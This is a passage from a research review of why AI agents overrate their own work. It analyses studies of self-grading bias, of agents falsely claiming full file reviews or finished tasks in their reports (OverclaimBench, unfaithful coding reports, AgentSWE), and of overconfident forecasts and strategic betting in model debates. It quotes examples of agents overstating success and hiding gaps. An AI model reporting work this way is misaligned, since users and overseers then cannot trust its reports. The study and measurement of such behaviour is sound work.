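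Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when an error was the user's and when it was their own. Shifting their activity towards the pattern seen with user errors made them correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" also increased corrections but caused little of this shift, so there seem to be at least two ways to prompt a correction.

A habit of consistency alone doesn't explain why models were so much less lenient towards another model's patch in the same position. The leniency may also depend on some sign that the text is the model's own, such as its style or predictability. Khullar and colleagues suspect some kind of recognition, but they didn't identify what the models recognise.

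The bias may also arise because the conversation still contains the model's argument for a faulty approach, and the model accepts that argument again when it grades the result. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bias remained when the researchers removed the hidden reasoning before asking for a rating. Rereading the argument could still make the bias worse in long agent runs, but the study didn't test those.

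The third explanation resembles choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to favour an option more after choosing it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) looked for this bias in models by asking them to choose between two latitudes for a city. The models then answered again, sometimes after advice attributed to another model. Their first answer was either left visible or replaced with "xx".

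Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its options. With no advice and the first answer hidden, the model's final confidence was almost exactly what its initial confidence justified. With the first answer visible, its final confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information.

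On an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the bias disappeared. Unlike in the patch experiment, stating who wrote the answer made a large difference. One explanation is that such a statement can stop a model from treating an earlier answer as its own, but doesn't easily make it treat text in a user's message that way.

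Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model treats its earlier choice as a sign that the evidence favoured that choice. This would produce something like human commitment without any wish to have been right. But the model also gave opposing advice more than twice the weight it deserved, so it wasn't generally stubborn. None of these experiments changed how much a model wanted to succeed, if models want anything, so they don't show desirability bias.

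### Grading in a fresh conversation

The simplest remedy is to copy the task and the finished work into a new conversation and ask for a grade there. Khullar and colleagues point out that asking a follow-up question in the original conversation can save computation, because the model can reuse what it has already computed. But a new conversation can be much shorter. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) estimates that a review needs about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the session that produced the work often contains more than 50,000.

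In Song's own experiment, reviewing in a fresh session had no clear advantage over reviewing once in the original session. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and writing that contained 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Fresh-session reviews scored 28.6% and single same-session reviews scored 27.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7%.

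*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song's later analysis of the same records, also found no clear sign that a fresh conversation changed which errors the model noticed. Of the errors found by either a fresh review or a same-session review, 60% were found by both. For two fresh reviews, the figure was 52%.

This is weak evidence against the benefit of a fresh conversation. The same-session reviewer could see the original request and the fresh reviewer couldn't. Many of the reviews were also in different languages, which may have affected the automatic scoring. Song excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results. With that run included, the fresh reviews would have been significantly better. The errors were planted, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when models judged work they had just generated.

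Even if a fresh conversation removes self-attribution bias, the grade can still be much too high. Kaddour and colleagues had separate copies of a model review finished patches, and the copies were still far too confident, which leniency towards a model's own earlier turn can't explain.

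## Do agents report more work than they did?

Much of an agent's final report describes what the agent did. Researchers can often check these claims against a log, unlike a grade, which is an opinion about how good the work is. The software that runs the agent records each command, each file the agent opens and the results. To check a claim such as "I reviewed all 100 files", a researcher searches the log for the actions that would make it true.

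Sometimes the log neither confirms nor contradicts a claim. In one session from Yang and colleagues' study of unfaithful work reports, an agent ran a code checker but filtered its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The filtered output shows that the check ran, but not whether it found errors, and a later check found one. Yang and colleagues counted the report as unfaithful, but it wouldn't count as overclaiming, because nothing in the log at that point contradicted it.

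Even when the log contradicts a report, it doesn't show what the agent believed. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained that. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have sincerely mistaken a familiar argument for the one in the file. Another agent might knowingly leave out that it had skipped something. A third might write "I reviewed every file" because reviews often end that way, without having kept track of which files it had reviewed. All three would produce the same false sentence, so overclaiming isn't direct evidence that agents are too optimistic about their work.

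### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to measure how often agents claim to have read more than they did. The tasks included a security audit of 100 code files, a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a work plan drawn from 519 documents. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review. The agents could have read every file, since the tools worked and the largest set filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models (a context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). The other sets filled at most 27%.

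Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The test for whether an agent had opened a file was lenient. A file counted as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if the line came from a search result or was read by a helper agent. A filename alone did not count. Even by this test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that passed the test for every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines.

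A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent told the user it had read everything, admitted that its review was partial, or didn't mention the gap. The judge was given the agent's final message, any saved report and a list of the files the agent had opened, but not the log. A program had already worked out which files each agent opened, so the judge's mistakes could affect the split between these groups but not the 67.9%.

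| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of these: claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
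| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| **All runs** | **68%** | **53%** | **28%** | **20%** |

Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if the agent either claimed to have done a full review or didn't mention that its review was incomplete. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of incomplete runs, and only these are overclaims in the strict sense. But the omissions were also misleading, because the user had asked how the agent scoped its review.

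Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading runs, but the comparison between models is uncertain. The judge was also a Claude model, and judges can favour models from their own family. But the researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks especially hard for that model.

Smyth and colleagues also used unusually demanding tasks with large sets of interconnected files, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents skip files in ordinary use.

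To test how skipping files could harm users, the researchers had planted 15 defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off and a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects they could have found. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%, and those that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%.

The agents that admitted a partial review missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, but their admission gives the user a reason to look again. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. The averages mix easy and hard reviews, so the factor of 1.8 doesn't measure the effect of making a false claim. Agents missed defects mostly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence and only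 1.8% of the others.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work, using logs that developers of public software projects had chosen to share. They drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 reports about work on a task. One researcher compared each report with the log, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing, and they left claims undecided when the log didn't contain enough evidence to judge them.

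That figure is close to the 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs in which an agent falsely claimed a full review, but the similarity is a coincidence. A work report contains several claims, and a single wrong number could put the whole report among the 162. The rate is lower when counted by claim. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its error rates imply that about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

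The detector, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and check each one against the log, guided by a list of common kinds of error. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. For example, FaithDetector, but not the simpler prompt, flagged an agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector can be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, even though the installation command normally creates it.

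Yang and colleagues sorted a different sample of 339 disputed claims into categories to find out what kinds of false claims agents make. A claim could belong to more than one category.

| Kind of error | Share of disputed claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong branch |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14 |
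| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent said a program printed no closing message in trial runs, and the user produced a trial run with the message |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

Many of the overstatements followed real work. In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. This looks more like a hasty inference than an invention. Users still had to send three more messages to resolve a typical dispute.

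The 69.3% depends heavily on how the researchers found the claims. They included a claim only if a user had challenged it and the agent had then admitted the problem. Users notice when a feature doesn't work, but few would complain that an agent had done more than it reported. An agent may also concede too easily, as Gemma 3 12B did when it received opposing advice. Yang and colleagues guarded against false admissions by checking the claims against the logs and leaving out 56 that they couldn't settle, but they couldn't correct for errors that nobody complained about. The figure therefore applies only to errors that users caught, and we can't tell from it whether agents' errors as a whole overstate success more often than they understate it.

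### Do the errors lean one way?

OverclaimBench can't settle this question either, because it grouped together all runs that opened every file, whatever the agent reported. An agent that finished its review but called it partial would not have counted as making an error.

A better test would catch reports that understate the work as well as those that overstate it. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *AgentSWE*. They had five models build new AI agents from written requirements and improve existing ones, then compared each model's final report with its actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received. They didn't count a report as wrong merely because the delivered agent later failed a hidden test.

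The models wrote 61 final reports on these two kinds of task. In 40 they asserted completion, and in 21 they admitted partial work or failure. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which asserted completion. If nine contradictions had fallen on the 61 reports at random, the chance of all nine landing among those 40 would be about 1.6%. (Five models wrote all the reports, often about the same tasks, so the reports aren't fully independent and the true chance is probably somewhat higher.)

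There is an innocent reason to expect this pattern, though. A report that admits failure claims less, so it is harder to contradict. The tasks were also so hard that the newly built agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden tests, so the models had little success to understate. A fairer test would use tasks that agents complete about half the time.

Some details in the nine reports weren't flattering, either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made its work look worse than it was by reporting that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22. But the same report left out four tasks on which the delivered version had done worse than before.

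The agents that the models had extended also overclaimed. In 13 of the 33 runs where a model delivered an extended agent, the agent reported at least one outcome that its own logs or files contradicted. One reported that a workspace change had been applied exactly once, but the local files had not changed.

The evidence suggests that agents report more work than they did. However, only one comparison could have shown them reporting less, and it is small and comes from tasks that agents usually fail.

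### Carelessness, lost context and rewards

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that miscounting explains little of the overclaiming. An agent that opened 235 of 240 files could mistakenly report opening them all, but if such slips were the main cause, false claims would be common after nearly complete reviews and rare after cursory ones. Agents may still be careless in a broader sense if they write their reports without looking back at what they did.

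Some of the reports that Wang and colleagues examined fit that description. In four of the six contradicted reports on newly built agents, the model reported that its code worked without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. It may have tested the program, edited it again and mistakenly treated the earlier test as still valid. A report by Qwen3.6 is harder to excuse. The model called its research agent complete and validated, with all citations working, one round after a judge had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

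Agents can also lose track of their work without being careless. The files in OverclaimBench fitted in the models' context windows, but a model can overlook something in its context, especially after a long run. In one AgentSWE run, GPT-5.5's final report described improvements it had made in its fourth round of work, but the evaluation had selected the higher-scoring version from the third round, which didn't contain them.

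Information can also get lost between agents. A main agent that gives files to helpers may receive only their summaries, without a record of what they skipped. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegation in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring the use of helpers in some runs and forbidding it in the others.

| | Helpers forbidden | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that missed a file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
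| Of these: claimed a full review | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of these: claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Agents working alone overclaimed often, so poor communication with helpers can't be the main cause. Requiring helpers roughly halved the number of false claims, mostly because more reviews were complete. But when a review with helpers left a gap, the main agent reported it only 6% of the time, compared with 19% for agents working alone. The main agent may often not have known about the gap, but the reviews that remained incomplete with helpers could also have differed in other ways.

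If training rewards convincing reports, that would explain why errors favour success, since claiming to have done the work takes less effort than doing it. Carelessness and lost context don't obviously explain the pattern. Smyth and colleagues didn't test the training explanation, however, and the causes could also combine. If an agent has lost the context showing whether it read every file, it still has to write something, and training could make "complete" its usual answer.

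### False completion claims in system cards

Developers describe the tests they ran on a new model in documents called system cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without checking them.

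Other honesty tests in the cards measure something different. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complied with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The agents in OverclaimBench had no such instructions, and nobody established what they believed. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, the newest, has separate sections on impossible tasks, self-serving bias and honesty, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

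According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This large improvement on Anthropic's own test doesn't carry over to long file reviews in OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs.

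## Does having a goal raise an agent's forecast?

Agents like the one repairing the login service usually overestimate their chances of success. To test whether having a goal causes this, researchers would have to compare forecasters that differ only in whether they are pursuing success.

### An experiment with four conditions

An agent pursuing success is both doing a task and standing to gain from it, so the experiment should vary the two separately. Suppose an agent writes a software patch, and researchers copy the record of its work into four new conversations before testing the patch. In two conversations, the record appears as the model's own earlier work, and in the other two as another agent's. Within each pair, one prompt promises a reward if the patch passes and the other promises one for an accurate forecast. In each conversation, the model then estimates the chance that the patch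 will pass.

The patch already exists, so a copy with the goal of having it pass can't raise the patch's chances by working harder. The table uses invented numbers to show four possible results for a set of patches, 30% of which pass.

| What affects the forecast | Own work, reward for success | Own work, reward for accuracy | Another's work, reward for success | Another's work, reward for accuracy |
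|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither role nor reward | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The reward | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Doing the work | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Doing the work and gaining from success | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the reward alone raised forecasts, the models would show desirability bias, like football fans who want their team to win but don't play. If doing the work alone raised them, the cause could be self-attribution bias, which doesn't require a wish to succeed. The clearest evidence that pursuing a goal raises forecasts would be an increase only when a model had done the work and also stood to gain. But in all three cases, even the lowest forecasts are 20 points too high, so the goal would explain only part of the overconfidence.

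A model rewarded only for success has no reason to forecast carefully, so it would be better to reward accuracy in all four conversations and add a reward for success in two of them. The experiment would also miss any effect a goal has during the work, such as leading an agent to look mainly for signs that its approach is sound. To measure that, researchers would have to set the goal before the work begins, and the agents might then gather different information.

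A promised reward may also fail to motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested models on four writing tasks, including grant abstracts and translations. The quality of their work changed when the prompt urged them on or gave them a relevant role, but it didn't reliably change when they were offered outcomes they had seemed to prefer in choice tests. So if a reward left a model's forecasts unchanged, the model might not have been pursuing that reward.

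Researchers could first check whether the reward changes how hard a model tries. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Models fell far short of that level even when the prompt included a motivating statement.

No published study seems to have covered all four conditions. Barkan and colleagues' working agents were overconfident even though only accuracy counted, so an agent doesn't need an explicit reward for success to forecast too high. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) gave models a million fictional "LLMCoin" to bet on whether another model would answer correctly, and compared their forecasts with forecasts made without a stake. This tests the effect of rewarding observers for accuracy, but not of rewarding them when the other model succeeds.

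### Debates between models

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied models that had a reason to want to succeed at the task they were doing. They held 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. In each debate, two different models argued opposite sides of a motion over three rounds. After writing each speech, a model privately placed a bet from 0 to 100 representing its estimated chance of winning.

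The average bet was 72.9% after the opening speech, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. Only one side can win a debate, so the average should be 50%. By the end, the debaters were 33 points too confident. This calculation doesn't depend on Prasad and Nguyen's AI judges, which often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave the same debate different verdicts.

In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with a bet above 75%. Two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both have good grounds for such confidence, because each placed its bet before seeing its opponent's latest speech. Prasad and Nguyen therefore overstate slightly when they call this outcome logically impossible.

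Calibrated debaters couldn't both bet at least 75% this often, though. Let a be the share of debates in which one side bets at least 75%, and b the share in which the other side does. Calibrated debaters win at least three quarters of these bets, and each debate has only one winner, so ¾(a + b) can't exceed 1, and a + b can't exceed 4/3. They lose at most a quarter of these bets, and one side loses whenever both bet this much. Both can therefore do so in at most ¼(a + b) of the debates, which is no more than a third.

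Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, after telling them that their opponents were equally capable.

| Opponent | Average bet after opening | Average bet after closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| An identical model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| An identical model, with bets made public | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
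| An identical model, with both told their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Models debating copies of themselves had no reason to think they were the stronger side, yet their confidence started too high and rose by 11 points during the debate. Telling them that their chance of winning was 50% corrected their average opening confidence, although individual models' averages ranged from 36% to 57%. Their confidence still rose by 7 points after that, mostly between the opening and the rebuttal.

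These results show that the debaters were overconfident as a group, but not that the goal of winning made them so. Every debater had a side to defend, and the results include no comparison with a model that had none. Each debater had also seen more of its own case than of its opponent's. It had written one speech and read none of its opponent's before the first bet, and had written three and read two before the last. A neutral reader of the same speeches might also have favoured that debater's side.

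Other experiments make this explanation plausible. Kumaran and colleagues found that models became more confident merely because their first answer was visible. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated belief shifted in 72.7% of cases when a persuader supplied relevant facts. Reading also shifted models' beliefs, and on some topics longer texts produced more shifts.

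The order of the speeches could also matter. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models discounted weak evidence when it contradicted stronger evidence they had seen earlier. A debater that begins with its own case might discount its opponent's replies in the same way, whether or not its goal is to win.

Prasad and Nguyen reduced the rise in confidence while still giving the debaters sides to argue. When they asked each model to consider why its opponent could win as well as why it would win itself, average confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. When they falsely told models that their opponent was highly skilled, opening confidence hardly changed, but the later rise fell from 11 points to 7.

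This suggests that much of the rise came from the debaters' attention to their own case. A wish to win could still have contributed by directing their attention there.

Two additions to the study would distinguish between these explanations. A copy of the model that was not assigned a side could read exactly what a debater had read and then estimate that debater's chance of winning. Other debaters could argue as before but receive a reward if the opposing side won. Neither addition should cost much, since Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 on model access for their experiments.

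### Doing a task and watching someone else do it

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, did compare doing with watching, using a model that is now very old, Claude 1.3. The model chose repeatedly between two slot machines, each of which paid either 1 point or −1. In some rounds, the prompt instead reported what "someone else" had played and won. From the model's choices, the researchers worked out how much each result changed its estimate of a machine's value:

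new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The learning rate α measures how much a result changes the estimate, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the latest result replaces the old estimate). For machines the model had chosen, α was 0.35 when the result was better than expected and 0.08 when it was worse. When someone else had played, a single rate for good and bad results fitted the model's choices best.

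A difference this large can produce a lot of optimism. Take a machine that wins half the time, and count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The estimate V settles, on average, where the upward and downward changes balance:

0.5 × 0.35 × (1 − V) = 0.5 × 0.08 × V

This gives V = 0.35 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.81, so the model would choose as if the machine won 81% of the time. With equal learning rates, V would be 0.5.

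Points from the model's own plays counted towards its total and points from someone else's didn't, so the researchers changed the role and the reward together. Pursuing a reward may have made the model optimistic, but the change in role could also explain the result. The model also never stated a probability. The learning rates summarise its choices, and a process other than optimism could have produced the same choices.

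The optimism may not have been a mistake. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks solely to earn as much as possible from slot machines like these, and the networks developed the same asymmetry. They argue that learning more from good results can therefore be rational in such a task. If so, an agent could come to overvalue its chosen course because that helps it earn rewards, even if it feels nothing like hope.

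Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested whether models keep investing in a failing choice, as people tend to do when they made the choice themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini played a financial executive dividing $20 million between two company divisions, one of which had received all of an earlier investment. When that division had since done badly, o4-mini gave it slightly less on average if the model had made the earlier choice itself ($4.65 million) than if a predecessor had ($5.18 million).

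The results were very different when the prompt gave the executive a personal stake. In this version, the executive had championed the failing division for over two decades, owned stock options tied to it and was going through a divorce. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. But an executive with those stock options has a financial reason to support the division even if its prospects are poor. The researchers also added all the pressures at once and asked the model only for an investment decision, so we don't know whether any of them changed its forecast.

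A personal stake doesn't always make models selfish. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to divide resources among several people, then assigned them the role of one of the recipients. Some answers favoured the model's own role, while others sacrificed its interests to benefit others.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are too hopeful about their own ideas. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and carried them out. These three models and two others then predicted how each change would affect the program's score. The analysis covered 269 changes and adjusted for the quality of each idea and each model's general optimism.

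Models predicted almost the same results for their own ideas as for other models' ideas. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations of the actual score changes, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This is good evidence that authorship alone doesn't raise a forecast, at least when the model sees the idea in a new prompt.

But the average could hide a bias towards success. Bansal and colleagues asked the models for ideas, half meant to improve the score and half meant to make it worse. A model that was too confident in its own ideas would expect too much improvement from the first half and too much harm from the second, and the two errors would cancel out in the average. Analysing the halves separately would be an easy way to check for this. The models also had nothing to gain from their predictions, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a goal.

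### Forecasts for another model's patches

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether self-preference explained the overconfidence they found. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro to estimate the chance that finished patches were correct, using 25 patches in each comparison.

| Forecaster | Patches by GPT-5.2-Codex | Patches by Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

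GPT and Gemini both gave GPT's patches higher average forecasts than Gemini's patches, by 23 points and 19 points respectively. All four averages were too high, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overestimates.

Part of the difference was justified, because GPT's patches were better: over the full set of 100 tasks, 35% of them passed, compared with 22% of Gemini's. If these rates also held for the smaller samples, GPT was overconfident by 39 points about its own patches and 29 about Gemini's, while Gemini was overconfident by 50 points about its own and 56 about GPT's. Self-preference would then add about 10 points to GPT's overconfidence and subtract about 6 from Gemini's. Both figures are very uncertain because they are based on only 25 patches.

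The forecasters hadn't written these patches in the same conversation and had no stated reward for success, yet their forecasts were roughly 30 to 55 points too high. So overconfidence of that size doesn't require doing the task or having an explicit goal of completing it. A goal might add to the overconfidence, but Kaddour and colleagues didn't test agents that had one.

These results also don't rule out a goal that models acquire in training. If a model has learned to favour success whenever it sees a coding task, a copy that only reviews patches may favour it too. Changing the prompt wouldn't remove that tendency, nor would using another company's model as the reviewer if it was trained in a similar way.

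The errors were mostly overestimates of success. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of forecasts for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of forecasts for successful attempts were below 30%. We would expect this if having a goal raised the models' forecasts, but also if the models usually gave high numbers. In a better test, researchers would also ask for the chance of failure, since a model that merely favours high numbers would overestimate both.

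### Can OptimismBench detect optimism?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did ask for both probabilities. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. These should add up to 100%. They combined the answers into a score called Skew, which they read as optimism when positive and pessimism when negative:

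Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Skew stays the same if the two answers change places, so it can't show which outcome a model favours.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 70 | 40 | +10 |
| 40 | 70 | +10 |

If the true chance of success is 50%, a model that puts success at 90% and failure at 10% is very optimistic, and one that puts success at 10% and failure at 90% is very pessimistic, but both have a Skew of zero. A model that puts success at 40% and failure at 70% counts as optimistic by this measure, even though it rates failure as far more likely.

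A little algebra shows what Skew does measure. Let q be the true chance of success in percent. Suppose optimism adds o points to the answer about success and takes o points from the answer about failure. Suppose the model also adds a points to whatever event the question mentions. Then:

P(success) = q + o + a

P(failure) = 100 − q − o + a

Skew = 2a

The optimism cancels out completely in the skew score, which shows whether a model's probabilities add up to too much or too little. A positive score could come from a tendency to overestimate the probability of whichever event the question mentions.

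In one of Cho and Koshiyama's examples, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. Cho and Koshiyama describe the response as pessimistic because its Skew is −8, although the two answers imply a 72% and an 80% chance of passing.

Fourteen of the 16 models had positive Skew, with scores from 4.2 to 16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. These scores rank the models by how far their answers add up to more or less than 100, not by how optimistic they are.

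The same applies to Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of raw text predictors with the assistants that developers made from them. The assistant's Skew was lower in all five Qwen pairs and higher in all four Llama pairs. They conclude that the training that turns a predictor into an assistant sets the direction of a model's bias. But when the smallest Llama model's Skew rose from −33.7 to 7.3, the sum of its answers rose from about 66 to 107, which is closer to the 100 that coherent answers would sum to. The assistant was more coherent, but this result doesn't show whether it was also more optimistic.

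Cho and Koshiyama also report the two answers separately. GPT-5.4-mini's averages were 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. These add up to more than 100%, and Cho and Koshiyama call this joint inflation rather than directional optimism. The table gives these averages for six models. Its last column averages P(success) with 100 − P(failure), which removes the tendency to overrate whichever event the question asks about.

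| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The models differ by about 21 points in Skew but only 5 in the implied chance of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are optimistic by Skew and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is pessimistic, yet the first two had a slightly lower implied chance of success than Sonnet. The implied chance can't show whether a model is too optimistic either, because the scenarios are invented and have no true success rate.

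The benchmark also provides little evidence about goals, because it instructed each model to answer as an outside observer rather than a participant. Cho and Koshiyama did try describing the person in the scenario as "you" or a friend, which changed the bias by less than 2 points. If they measured that change with Skew, any added optimism would have cancelled out. Measuring P(success) − P(failure) in both versions would show whether the model's forecasts were more optimistic when the scenario was about itself.

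### Reasoning towards a chosen answer

A model often gives reasons for its forecast, such as the clear issue and familiar code pattern in the login example. If the model reaches the forecast first and then generates reasons to support it, those reasons are poor evidence of how it reached the forecast.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found motivated reasoning in models answering multiple-choice questions. They asked three small open models each question with and without a hint towards one of the answers, and counted reasoning as motivated when a model switched to the hinted answer. Some hints came from a supposed expert, some were hidden in formatting code, and some were presented as the model's own earlier answer. Hints of the last kind had the strongest effect.

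The models often didn't mention the hint and argued for the new answer as if they had reached it independently. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a classifier to predict whether a model would switch answers, using the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. The classifier did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all the reasoning.

In psychology, motivated reasoning usually means reasoning towards a conclusion you want. The experiment gave these models a hint but no reason to want a particular answer, and the questions weren't forecasts. It suggests how an early impression of success could lead an agent to argue convincingly for a high forecast, but it doesn't show that having a goal creates that impression.

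Prasad and Nguyen also compared models' bets in debates with the numerical estimates that some models wrote in their private reasoning beforehand. The two didn't match in 9.4% of these cases when different models debated privately, and in 20.4% when identical models debated and could see each other's bets. Some models said they were betting strategically. Models may therefore give high public forecasts partly to influence their opponents, which is another reason to ask for forecasts privately.

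Training may be a better way to give a model a goal than promising it a reward in a prompt. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that training models towards a preference, in either direction, steadily increased motivated reasoning when later instructions conflicted with that preference. Researchers could adapt this to forecasting by training one copy of a model to complete tasks and another to predict their outcomes accurately, then asking both about the same finished work. They would also have to check that both copies had learned equally well how hard the tasks were, because a difference in knowledge could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the goal.

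## What else could make the forecasts too high?

The forecasters in Kaddour and colleagues' tests were far too confident even without an explicit goal, so something else must have raised their estimates. Some possible causes don't involve any goal, and one of them would affect even an agent whose individual estimates were right on average.

### Choosing the plan that looks best

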